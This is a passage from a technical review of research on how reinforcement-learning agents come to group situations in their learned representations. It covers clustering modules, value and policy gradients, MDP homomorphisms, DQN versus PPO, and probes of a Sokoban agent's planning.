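A harder test would show evaluators a clip and ask them to choose among all eight descriptions. Someone guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the pattern of mistakes would show which clusters people can't tell apart. Evaluators could also rate groups of clips chosen at random, to see whether those receive lower ratings. Without such a comparison, a mean rating of 4.5 shows that people found the descriptions reasonable, but not that the clusters are distinct.

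### Does the module find clusters or make them?

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues presented vector quantisation as a way to improve clusters, and their results show that it can do so strongly. They used CartPole, a simple task where the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state is four numbers, giving the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. They drew 2,000 states at random from the allowed ranges and ran them through the encoders of three trained agents, one with plain PPO and two with vector quantisation. Because the states did not come from the agents' own play, differences in which states the agents visited can't explain the results.

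The plain PPO agent's representations were scattered. Those from when it pushed the cart one way were mostly on the left of the plot and those from when it pushed the other way were mostly on the right, with no clear boundary between them. The agents with vector quantisation had representations packed so tightly around the codes that Zhang and colleagues had to enlarge the plot to show any spread.

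The tight clusters in the 2022 agents come largely from the training method. The pull towards the codes isn't the only cause, because both agents also had a loss that trained the codes to predict the policy's preferred action, and one had another loss that pushed codes apart. But all of these losses were meant to improve the clustering. CartPole is also a smooth problem, in which the pole can lean at any angle, so it isn't obvious that an agent's representation should fall into separate groups.

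The added structure also changed the agent's behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the CartPole states, all three agents kept the maximum score of 500. At the highest noise level tested, the plain agent averaged 283, the basic vector-quantised agent 343 and the version with separated codes 440. This may be a good reason to use vector quantisation, but it also means that the agent with clusters differs from the ordinary agent and doesn't simply show the same structure more clearly.

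Zhang and colleagues drew a t-SNE map of the representations of a plain PPO agent trained on Procgen games and found no clear clusters. This is fairly strong evidence that the agent has no well-separated clusters, because t-SNE usually shows such clusters when they exist and tends to exaggerate clusters in general. It isn't conclusive, since a few unusual points can keep t-SNE from showing groups, and a smooth representation could still place frames with similar meanings near each other. But the result doesn't support the idea that the plain agent has eight distinct groups that a better map would show.

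Zhang and colleagues accept that the added losses tighten the clusters, but argue that the module sharpens an organisation that reinforcement learning produces anyway. This could well be right, because the losses don't directly train the module to separate frames by meaning, such as those before a high ledge from those before a low one. If the clusters match that distinction, the encoder must have represented it somehow.

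The losses can make frames appear to form separate groups. Suppose again that frames are spread evenly along a line, and that two codes divide the line into halves. If the loss then draws each frame halfway towards the centre of its half, a gap appears in the middle and the silhouette score rises from 0.63 to 0.83. The loss creates this gap, whereas the order of the frames along the line was already real and does not change.

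The eight Ninja clusters are reasonable evidence that an agent places frames with similar meanings near one another. They are weaker evidence that it sorts frames into separate groups, because the module meant to detect that separation can also produce it.

A stop-gradient between the module and the encoder would be one way to tell the two apart. The module could still learn a map of the encoder's representations, but its losses couldn't change them, so any separation in those representations would have some other source. The measurement has to use the representations rather than the two-dimensional map, because the losses could still tighten the map.

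Two further precautions would make such a test more informative. The first is to keep the cluster number out of the policy's input, because otherwise the policy will learn from representations that include a label added by the module. The second is to train the same module on the frozen, random encoder of an untrained agent. If the clusters look nearly as good there, the architecture and the frames account for most of them. The released code can train plain PPO agents as well as agents with the module, so other researchers could make this comparison without starting from scratch.

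### Before and after training

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the agent's cluster changed from one step to the next in trained and untrained networks. If the cluster changes on a share $r$ of steps, the agent stays in a cluster for about $1/r$ steps on average. The last two columns show this average.

| Game | Share of steps with a change, untrained | Share of steps with a change, trained | Average stay, untrained (steps) | Average stay, trained (steps) |
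|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 0.2834 | 0.1081 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Jumper | 0.5829 | 0.2224 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Ninja | 0.2712 | 0.2680 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Training reduced the share by about 62% in both FruitBot and Jumper, but by only 1% in Ninja. This is surprising because the paper describes Ninja's clusters in the most detail. The untrained Ninja network already had about as much persistence as the trained one, as we might expect if persistence comes mainly from the similarity of consecutive frames.

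An average of 3.7 steps also seems short for some of the Ninja descriptions, such as crossing a platform and then making a high jump, which presumably takes longer. The average may combine long stays with many brief ones, as frames near a boundary switch back and forth between two clusters. For example, one stay of 28 steps and nine stays of one step would also average 3.7. The distribution of lengths would show whether the clusters mostly capture whole behaviours or often split them.

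The shares are also hard to interpret without a chance level. If the clusters appeared in random order, the expected share of steps with a change would be

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of frames in cluster $k$. With eight equally common clusters, this is 0.875, so a share of 0.27 would indicate a lot of persistence. But if 84% of the frames were in one cluster and 16% in another, a random order would also give 0.27, and the same result would indicate no persistence at all.

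This matters because networks may not use all their codes. In Zhang and colleagues' CartPole experiment, the agents used only some of the eight codes provided. If the trained FruitBot agent put most of its frames in one or two clusters, its share would fall even if the frames came in no particular order. In Ninja, the measure could instead hide a real difference, because an untrained network that used two clusters and a trained one that used eight could have the same share even though the trained network's clusters were much more persistent than chance. Dividing each share by its own chance level would remove most of this problem.

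The untrained network is also a poor baseline because its map and codebook are untrained too. The codes and the boundaries between clusters start at arbitrary positions. If a boundary happens to run through the middle of the frames, the agent will cross it often, and if all the frames lie nearest to one code, the agent will never change cluster. Jumper's high starting share of 0.58 may be due more to where the boundaries fell than to the encoder. An untrained encoder with a trained map and codebook would be a fairer baseline.

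Zhang and colleagues also measured the pixel distance between frames in the same cluster. It rose with training, so the trained networks group frames that look less alike. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that the clusters are semantic. Sorting the frames at random would also increase the distance, because each cluster would then contain a mix of all kinds of frames. A trained agent may also see a greater variety of places, which would raise the distance even with the same encoder.

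In FruitBot and Jumper, the clusters lasted longer after training and contained more varied frames. These results are more persuasive together, because we would expect both if the agent had learned to group situations by something other than their appearance. If training had made the clusters more random, the agent should have changed cluster more often, and if it had made the agent sort frames by scenery, the pixel distance within clusters should have fallen. The problems with the chance level and the codebook still apply, but this is the study's best evidence that training changed what the clusters represent.

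Even so, the comparison covers only the start and end of training, so it can't show how the clusters developed. They might have formed gradually, appeared early and stayed the same, or dissolved and formed again several times. The comparison also can't show whether exploration was responsible, because all of the agents learned with PPO from their own play and none learned from a fixed set of frames.

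Saving more checkpoints would not entirely solve the problem, because the control factor gives the clustering loss little weight when the agent's score is low and more as the agent learns. If clusters became tighter as the agent explored, the module's growing influence alone could explain it. Increasing the weight gradually is reasonable for training, since a strong clustering loss might interfere before the agent has learned anything useful, but it makes an agent with the module a bad subject for studying when clusters form. A plain PPO agent, or one with a stop-gradient in front of the module, would be better.

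### The removed carrot and the misleading wall

Some of the study's most useful evidence comes from particular frames of Jumper, in which Zhang and colleagues examined the effect of removing the carrot. The carrot covers only a few pixels, but finding it is the goal of the game. An encoder that grouped frames by overall appearance would represent the frame almost the same way with or without it. A clear shift to another cluster would show that the clusters are sensitive to a small detail that greatly affects what the agent should do.

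Erasing an object is a cleaner test than comparing two naturally occurring frames, because the rest of the picture stays the same. But a frame near the boundary between two clusters might switch after almost any change, so the researcher should also erase an unimportant object of the same size and repeat the test on many frames. In Jumper, the screen also includes a compass that points towards the carrot. Erasing only the carrot would leave the compass pointing to where it was, and the agent might still behave as if the carrot were there.

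In Ninja, Zhang and colleagues used the map to examine the agent's behaviour and found that it had mistaken a wall for the goal. The description of cluster 7 suggests how this could happen, as it combines moving to the right edge of the scene with touching the mushroom. In an ordinary level, the ninja does both at nearly the same time. An agent that learned to head for the wall would collect nearly as much reward as one that learned to look for the mushroom, so training would do little to teach it the difference.

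An engineer who looked only at the agent's average score might have missed this confusion. The map placed frames with a wall near frames with the mushroom, so a person looking through them could see that something was wrong. This is useful in practice even if the module tightened the clusters, because the agent being inspected includes the module.

But finding the two kinds of frame in the same cluster doesn't show why the agent acts as it does. The agent might represent walls and mushrooms similarly because they usually come at the same stage of a level, while its policy still responds to the small difference between them. To find out, one could build levels with the mushroom in the open and a wall somewhere else, and see which one the ninja runs towards.

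## What decides which situations an agent groups together?

Zhang and colleagues' module has losses that pull frames towards clusters. An ordinary PPO or DQN agent has no such losses and learns from reward alone. Even so, the arithmetic of the network's final step gives a simple reason to expect frames that need the same output to have similar representations.

### How reward moves a representation

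The step from representation to value is usually linear. The network multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat V(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the representation of state $s$, and $w$ is the list of output weights. Suppose the training target for this state is $y$, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot \phi(s))^2$. A training step that reduces this loss changes the weights, but it also changes the representation, by

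$$\Delta\phi(s) = \alpha\,\big(y - w \cdot \phi(s)\big)\,w$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracket is a single number, the current error. Every state therefore moves along the same direction, $w$, and the error determines how far it moves and which way. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, derive this rule as the starting point for a theory of how value learning shapes representations. Two states with the same target come to rest at the same point along $w$, however different their pixels are.

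For example, take three frames of Ninja. Frames A and B show the ninja beside the mushroom in two levels with different scenery, so both have a target of about 10. Frame C has the same scenery as A, but the ninja is about to land on a bomb, so its target is 0. Suppose each representation has two features, the value output depends only on the first ($w = (1, 0)$), and the second reflects the scenery.

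| Frame | Target | Features before training | Features after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (mushroom, level 1) | 10 | (2, 3) | (10, 3) |
| B (mushroom, level 2) | 10 | (5, −1) | (10, −1) |
| C (bomb, level 1) | 0 | (3, 3) | (0, 3) |

Before training, A is 1 unit from C and 5 from B. After training, it is 10 from C and 4 from B, so the agent now groups situations by expected reward instead of by scenery.

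The remaining distance of 4 between A and B comes entirely from the scenery. The value output ignores the second feature, so reducing the error doesn't require removing it. If the mushroom were worth 1 point instead of 10, A would end up at a distance of 1 from C and 4 from B, and the frames would still be grouped by scenery. Reward lines states up along the directions that the outputs depend on, but whether this produces visible clusters depends on what else the representation contains.

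In a real network, one encoder computes the features of every frame, so a training step that changes one frame's features changes those of others too. The output weights $w$ also change during training. Lyle and Rowland point out that when rewards are rare, a network can predict a value near zero everywhere by shrinking $w$. The features then almost stop changing, because the change in them is proportional to $w$. An agent that has never reached the mushroom may therefore have no groups formed by reward.

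The policy has a separate list of output weights for each action, and the network converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Leaving aside PPO's limit on the size of each update, an action pushes the representation by its advantage (how much better than expected it turned out) multiplied by

$$\nabla_{\phi(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s) = w_a - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, w_b$$

If the only actions are jumping and walking, this is always a multiple of $w_{\text{jump}} - w_{\text{walk}}$. So all the states in which jumping works better than expected move in the same direction, whether the reward is near or far.

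This affects whether an agent groups together two identical jumps, one early in a level and one just before the mushroom. The value objective pushes the two frames apart because it gives them different targets, but the policy objective pushes them together because it favours the same action in both.

### When are two situations the same?

Sharing an expected reward or a best action is a fairly loose criterion for treating two situations as the same. Researchers define stricter criteria for a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task mathematically by its states, actions, rewards, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and discount factor.

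Two states $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$ of bisimilar states,

$$r(s,a) = r(t,a) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(C \mid s, a) = \Pr(C \mid t, a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\Pr(C \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to some state in $C$. Each action must earn the same reward in both states and lead to each group of equivalent states with the same probability.

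An MDP homomorphism is more permissive because it allows the actions to be relabelled. For a task with a symmetry, it uses a map $g_s$ from states to states and a map $g_a$ from actions to actions, such that

$$\Pr(s' \mid s, a) = \Pr(g_s s' \mid g_s s,\, g_a a) \quad \text{and} \quad r(s,a) = r(g_s s,\, g_a a)$$

States that the map exchanges count as equivalent and can be merged into one.

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) illustrates the difference with a two-by-two grid. The bottom squares are $s_1$ (left) and $s_2$ (right), and the top squares are $s_3$ (left) and $s_4$ (right). The agent can move up, down, left or right, and its goal is $s_4$, which it reaches by moving up from $s_2$ or right from $s_3$.

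Bisimulation can't merge $s_2$ and $s_3$, because moving up earns the reward from $s_2$ but hits a wall from $s_3$. But reflecting the grid across the diagonal from $s_1$ to $s_4$ swaps the two squares, along with up and right, and down and left. Moving up from $s_2$ becomes moving right from $s_3$, and both reach the goal. The other moves match in the same way, so the reflection is a homomorphism that reduces four states to three. A table with one value for each state and action needs 16 entries for the original grid but only eight for the reduced one, because every entry has exactly one mirror image.

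The next table assumes a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Square | Value | Best action | Merged with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ (bottom left) | 0.9 | up or right | none |
| $s_2$ (bottom right) | 1 | up | $s_3$ |
| $s_3$ (top left) | 1 | right | $s_2$ |

An agent that groups squares by value would put $s_2$ with $s_3$, as the homomorphism does. An agent that groups them by action would separate $s_2$ from $s_3$, and put $s_1$ with whichever of them shares the action the agent happens to prefer in $s_1$.

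### One maze, two groupings

Halvagal and colleagues tested which of these groupings trained agents develop. Their maze, taken from an earlier study of mice, has six two-way choices on the path to the goal. The agent sees the maze from above, can move in four directions, and earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. The maze's branches have many symmetries, so a homomorphism can merge many states.

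Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with DQN and another with PPO until both solved the maze consistently. The networks had the same encoder, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units, and differed only in their outputs. Before and after training, the researchers recorded the representation of every state in the maze, subtracted the average, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. This is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Both measurements cover the whole maze, so a change in where the agent goes can't explain a difference between them.

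The DQN and PPO agents solved the same task with the same encoder design but grouped its states differently. In the DQN network, homomorphic states became similar, while states with the same best action had low similarity. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern.

The two groupings overlap little enough for the result to be meaningful. Only 2.4% of all pairs of states are homomorphic, whereas 30% share a best action. Because 62% of the homomorphic pairs also share a best action, an agent that groups homomorphic states will show some similarity between same-action states as a side effect. But PPO's grouping by action can't be a by-product of the homomorphism, because only 5% of the same-action pairs are homomorphic.

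It is less clear that DQN detects the homomorphism itself. Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze the value function has the same symmetry structure as the homomorphism, so DQN might just be grouping states by expected reward, as the gradient rule predicts. Separating the two explanations would require states that have equal values but are not equivalent. For example, one state could give a guaranteed reward of 5 and another an even chance of 10 or nothing, because no relabelling of actions turns one into the other.

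This grouping is also puzzling because DQN predicts a separate value for each action. In the small grid, moving up is worth more than moving right in $s_2$ and less in $s_3$, so the two squares have different targets and the gradient should not merge them completely. This probably matters less in a large maze, where distance from the goal changes the targets far more than the choice of action does. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent ten steps from the goal has action values between about 0.895 for stepping back and 0.914 for stepping forward, while forty steps away the values are between about 0.66 and 0.68. States at equal distances therefore have nearly the same targets even if their best actions differ.

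DQN trains on replayed experience and PPO on data from its current policy, so the groupings could reflect the data rather than the objective. To check this, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA(n), which learns values like DQN but collects its training data like PPO. They used a smaller maze with four levels of choices and retrained DQN and PPO on it. SARSA(n) grouped homomorphic states, as DQN did, and grouped states only weakly by action.

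This suggests that the objective is the main cause. SARSA(n) did need extra rewards based on its distance from the goal, which gave it direct information about the quantity that homomorphic states share, but DQN had produced the same grouping in the larger maze without such rewards. The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of changing data, because all three agents learned from their own play. It compares two ways of using a changing stream of data, with no agent trained on a fixed set.

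Halvagal and colleagues also tracked the groupings during training. In both agents, similarity first rose for pairs of states in general, then stayed high mainly for pairs that matched the agent's objective. These were homomorphic states for DQN and same-action states for PPO.

The early rise could come from an uneven split of the states into two opposing groups. It can't come from a shift that all states share, because subtracting the average would remove that. A value learner might at first discover only that a few states near the goal are valuable. If 90% of the states point one way and 10% point the opposite way, the average cosine similarity over all pairs is $(0.9 - 0.1)^2$, or 0.64. As the agent learns the values of more distant states, the large group would break up, and only states with similar values would stay together. This is a guess, but it fits the order of events.

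Each agent's characteristic pattern appeared before its performance peaked. Halvagal and colleagues take this to suggest that the representation becomes organised before the agent behaves well. That may be right, but the pattern could also have developed alongside the first improvements in behaviour.

### Beyond the maze

The contrast is weaker in other tasks. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, Halvagal and colleagues found that both DQN and PPO grouped states by action, so value learning doesn't rule out such grouping. When they compared 500 random states with their mirror images, only DQN made mirrored states more similar than random pairs. A shared action is unlikely to explain this similarity, because a mirrored pole normally needs the opposite push.

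In the Atari game Pong, DQN's representations of mirrored screens were only slightly more similar than those of random pairs of screens. PPO grouped screens by action only in its late layers, most strongly in the part that outputs the action. Some grouping in that part is almost inevitable, since the network has to use its activations there to choose an action.

Halvagal and colleagues also asked whether DQN's groupings help it learn a new game. They trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and then trained them on one of the other two games for 20 million steps. The pre-trained DQN agents had higher average scores than agents that started from scratch in five of the six pairings, although one of these gains was only 0.01. Pre-trained PPO agents did better in only one pairing. DQN's largest gain was from Space Invaders to Breakout,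 where the pre-trained agents averaged 5.45, compared with 4.15 for those that started from scratch.

The pattern across games only partly supports an explanation based on symmetry. Space Invaders and Breakout have a left–right symmetry, while Pong has a top–bottom one. DQN's score in Pong fell from 11.78 to 5.89 after training on Space Invaders, as one might expect if it had learned the wrong symmetry. But training on Breakout, which has the same symmetry as Space Invaders, raised the Pong score to 12.69. Each result is an average over only three training runs, and DQN and PPO differ in many ways besides their groupings. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link as a correlation and suggest testing whether it is causal by training PPO with a loss that imposes the homomorphism.

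Their last experiment used the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with no further training. They described a small version of the maze in text, asked the model to find its way from various starting points, and measured the similarity of its internal representations. States with the same best action had similar representations in all six prompt formats. Homomorphic states became more similar than other states at the same depth when the prompt drew the maze as a tree in text characters. This effect was weaker when the prompt listed the connections in order, and absent when it listed them in shuffled order. So the same weights can group the same states differently depending on the prompt, and the training objective alone doesn't determine the grouping in such a model.

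### An encoder with two objectives

A PPO agent has an actor, which learns a policy for choosing actions, and a critic, which learns to estimate values. In many versions, both use the same encoder. The maze agent had a shared encoder, and Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the actor's signal dominated it. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's loss dominates instead, the shared representation may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

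*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) shows why the actor and critic may need incompatible groupings of situations. In its example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent gets more reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part.

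The most compact representation for the actor has just two groups, parts to accept and parts to reject. The critic does not need that distinction. If the agent plays perfectly, its future reward depends on how many parts are left, so the critic's best representation has one group for each possible value. An actor that received only the critic's groups could not distinguish defective parts from good ones. Its best option would be to reject everything, since that avoids ending the episode.

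Garcin and colleagues then trained PPO agents on Procgen with separate encoders for the actor and the critic. They estimated how much knowing each representation reduces uncertainty about several facts about the game, a quantity called mutual information. The table gives the change in mutual information relative to an agent with a shared encoder.

| Information in the representation about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
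|---|---|---|
| Which training level the frame is from | −20% | +35% |
| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive frames | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The first row bears directly on whether an agent's groups are semantic, although an agent can encode information without clustering by it. The value of a frame depends on the rest of the level, such as how far away the mushroom is, so recognising a level by its scenery helps a critic that trains repeatedly on the same levels. A value objective can therefore encourage grouping by scenery as well as by situation. Knowing the level helps the actor less, since the same gap usually requires the same jump wherever it appears.

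This fits some of the clusters that Zhang and colleagues found in Ninja. Approaches to a higher ledge and to a lower ledge require different jumps, and they fell into different groups.

In the second row, separating the encoders increased the information about future reward in the actor's representation by 37%, even though it removed the critic's direct influence on that representation. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the frames themselves. The critic's estimates affect which actions PPO reinforces, and so which places the agent visits. After the separation, the frames contained more information about future reward, and the actor's encoder extracted about the same fraction of it as before. Changing the objective therefore changed the representation by changing the agent's data. This happened in ordinary PPO training, although Garcin and colleagues measured information and not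 clusters.

### States that follow one another

The largest difference is in the last row of the table. The critic's representation makes it much easier to tell whether one frame came straight after another, while the actor's makes it much harder. This is partly because neighbouring moments in an episode usually have similar values. How value functions learn may also contribute.

An agent can't know the full reward that follows a state until the episode ends. Most value learners avoid the wait by using the target $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$, the next reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state. This method, called temporal-difference learning, makes each state's target depend on the estimated values of the states that tend to follow it.

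Lyle and Rowland worked out what this does to a representation in a simplified case. The network has a very large number of value outputs, each predicting the future total of a different random reward, and the output weights stay fixed at their random starting values. Let $P$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the current policy. As training continues, the features of all the states approach

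$$\Phi = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} Z = Z + \gamma P Z + \gamma^2 P^2 Z + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $Z$ contains independent random numbers for each state. Each state's features are thus a discounted sum of random numbers from the states the agent is likely to visit next. Two states that lead to the same places get similar features, even if they look different.

Suppose there are two rooms with two states each. At each step, the agent moves to each state of its own room (including the one it is in) with probability 0.45 and to each state of the other room with probability 0.05:

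$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.45 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.45 & 0.45 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.45 & 0.45 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.45 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now give each state a number, for example 1 in the first room and −1 in the second. From a state in the first room, the expected number after one step is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. The pattern keeps its shape and shrinks to 0.8 of its size, so it is an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue 0.8. A pattern that changes slowly along the agent's path has an eigenvalue near 1, and the formula for $\Phi$ multiplies each pattern by $1/(1 - \gamma\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights are:

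| Pattern over the four states | What it distinguishes | Eigenvalue | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 1 | 10 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | The two rooms | 0.8 | 3.57 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | The states of the first room | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | The states of the second room | 0 | 1 |

The first pattern has the same value in every state, so it cannot separate them. The pattern that distinguishes the rooms has a weight of 3.57, and the rest have a weight of 1. In the random numbers $Z$, all four states are typically the same distance apart. In $\Phi$, they cluster by room, even though no reward distinguishes the rooms. A state in the other room is typically about 2.6 times as far away as the other state in the same room, which corresponds to a silhouette score of about 0.62.

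If the policy changes so that the agent moves to each of the four states with probability 0.25, the eigenvalues become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The pattern for the rooms then has a weight of 1, like the patterns within each room, so the clusters disappear even though the states and their appearance have not changed.

A changing policy could plausibly change an agent's clusters in this way. But a recording of the first policy has the same transition probabilities as live play, so a network trained on the recording would also group states by room. In the example, the groups depend on the agent's behaviour in the data, and they can form even if that behaviour stays the same throughout training.

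The mathematics doesn't apply directly to a typical agent, which has few value outputs and trains their weights along with the encoder. Lyle and Rowland simulated a grid of four rooms and allowed these weights to change. With 20 outputs, a feature at first resembled one of the slow patterns but later converged to the pattern that alternates fastest between neighbouring states. With a single output, the features changed little.

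Which situations an agent groups together also depends on how it learns values. Lyle and Rowland show that in the simplest case, where the agent stores a separate value for each state, temporal-difference estimates gain information about transitions as they approach the correct values. Monte Carlo estimates, which use the complete rewards of finished episodes, move directly to the correct values without gaining any extra information.

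Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to outputs whose weights keep adjusting to the representation. They also assumed that the agent predicts one reward for each state and that all states count equally. Their results suggest that temporal-difference learning then either settles on the slowest patterns or doesn't settle at all. When each move is as likely as its reverse, as in the two rooms, Monte Carlo learning ends with the same features, but in general the two methods differ.

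In their example of features that never settle, the agent visits three states in a fixed cycle. With two features per state, the representation rotates indefinitely, even though the policy and the data stay the same. Continued change in a representation therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent's experience is changing.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) shows that when an agent stores a separate value for each state, the error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to $\exp(-t(1 - \gamma\lambda))$, where $t$ is training time. In the two rooms, 43% of the error in the difference between the rooms remains at $t = 3$, but only 5% of the error in the differences between states within each room. Temporal-difference learning thus learns the differences between neighbouring states first and the slow, large-scale patterns last,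 even though it can give those slow patterns the most weight in the final representation.

This may push a network towards treating neighbouring states separately. In tasks with frequent rewards, Lyle and colleagues measured how much a training update for one state changed the network's outputs for others. The effect was weaker in networks trained with temporal-difference learning than in untrained networks or those trained with policy-gradient methods. In theory, then, value learning merges successive states under certain conditions but not as a general rule, and Garcin and colleagues' critic in Procgen suggests that similar merging can happen in practice.

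Closeness in time can't fully explain the maze result either. Homomorphic states lie in different branches and may be many steps apart, so the agent rarely passes from one to the other. DQN made them similar anyway, presumably because they have the same value.

### Groupings that researchers impose

Many methods train the grouping directly rather than leaving it to reward. Echchahed and Castro describe metric-based methods, which train the distance between two representations to match a chosen measure of how similar the states are. A bisimulation loss, for example, brings two states together if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar states. Contrastive methods pull related frames together and push unrelated ones apart. Related frames may be close in time or altered versions of the same picture.

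These methods can make agents learn faster or cope better with new levels, but they don't show which states an agent groups together when it learns from reward alone, because a researcher decides in advance which states should be similar. For example, a contrastive loss that pulls together frames close in time is meant to produce clusters that persist over time. Likewise, Agarwal and colleagues found aligned jumps in their jumping game after training with a loss that rewarded that alignment.

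An imposed grouping can also conflict with the one the agent needs. Garcin and colleagues applied MICo, a loss that arranges representations according to differences in value, to the actor's encoder in Procgen. In most cases, the representation then contained more information about value and the level the frame came from, but less about actions. The agents also generally scored worse.

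## When in training do the groupings appear, and do they last?

Zhang and colleagues compared agents only before and after training. Finding out when a grouping appears requires saving checkpoints during training and examining each one. Halvagal and colleagues did this with their maze agents and found that each agent's characteristic grouping appeared before the agent's performance peaked. Two larger studies, of agents that play Sokoban and chess, tracked concepts instead of clusters. At each checkpoint, the researchers trained probes to measure how well they could read certain facts from the network's activations.

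### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on levels with four boxes and asked whether it plans ahead. The agent had no simulator of the game to search with, so any planning had to happen in its activations.

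Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the eight-by-eight board and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things from a square's 32 numbers. The first is whether the agent will step onto that square again before the episode ends, and if so, in which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off that square, and if so, in which direction. The possible outputs for each are up, down, left, right and never.

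They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision $P$ (how often the probe is right when it gives a certain answer) with recall $R$ (what share of the squares with that answer it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the five answers. It is a better measure than accuracy here because the agent never returns to most squares. If the correct answer is "never" for 80% of squares, a probe that always predicts "never" has 80% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.18.

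The following scores are averages of the five F1 scores that Bush and colleagues report for each probe of the finished agent.

| What the probe reads | Agent's future steps | Future box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| The square's contents on the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The agent's memory, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| The agent's memory, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| The agent's memory, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

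The top row is a weak baseline, because a probe that reads a single square gets no information about the walls and boxes around it. When the probe could read a three-by-three patch of the board, its scores rose to 0.46 and 0.52. Those are still far below the scores from the agent's memory, so the network has computed a good deal about the agent's future that a linear probe can't get from the nearby squares.

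To find out when this information appeared, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps of play for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million steps. The probes' scores rose mostly near the start of this period. At 50 million steps, they were still somewhat lower than the finished agent's, so the remaining four-fifths of training seem to have improved the representations only slightly. (The probes for the finished agent also had three times as many training episodes, but a probe with 160 weights probably gains little from the extra data.)

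### Why each checkpoint needs a new probe

Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every checkpoint because the correct answers depend on what the agent does. If an early agent never enters a corridor that a later one always walks up, the correct answer for a square in that corridor changes from "never" to "up", although the board is the same. Using the later agent's answers for both checkpoints would test whether the early network can predict a different agent's behaviour.

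A new probe is also needed if the network changes how it represents a fact. For example, one of the 32 numbers might be positive for "up" at one checkpoint and negative for "up" at the next. The old probe would then be wrong every time, even though the information would be as easy to read as before.

Retraining solves both problems, but it makes the scores harder to compare. An early agent acts partly at random, and no probe can predict a random choice. If the agent is equally likely to turn left or right at a fork, whatever the board looks like, even the best possible probe will be wrong half the time. The scores could therefore rise because the network represents the agent's future better or because that future has become easier to predict, and the probes alone can't distinguish the two.

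### Does the agent use what the probe reads?

Bush and colleagues tested whether this information affects the agent's behaviour by changing the fully trained agent's memory during play. Each probe has 32 weights for each possible answer. Adding the weights for "up" to a square's 32 numbers should make the network represent that square as one the agent will enter going up.

They designed levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. Without interference, the agent took the short one. They then added the trained probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. The routes were paths for the agent in some levels and for a box in others. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, with the probe's weights and with random weights of similar size.

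| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, trained weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, and their success rate on the agent's path had a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points between sets of weights. But the trained weights did much better in every layer, which is strong evidence that the finished agent uses these representations to choose its route. In another set of levels that the agent normally failed, similar changes to its memory helped it find the solution.

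The evidence of use is weaker for the earlier checkpoints. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before it moved, which gave the network 15 extra updates to its memory, and counted how many more of 1,000 levels it solved. Checkpoints with higher probe scores gained more from the extra time, as we would expect if the agent used it to improve a plan. But these checkpoints all come from one training run, in which many abilities presumably improved together, so we can't conclude from the correlation that one caused the other.

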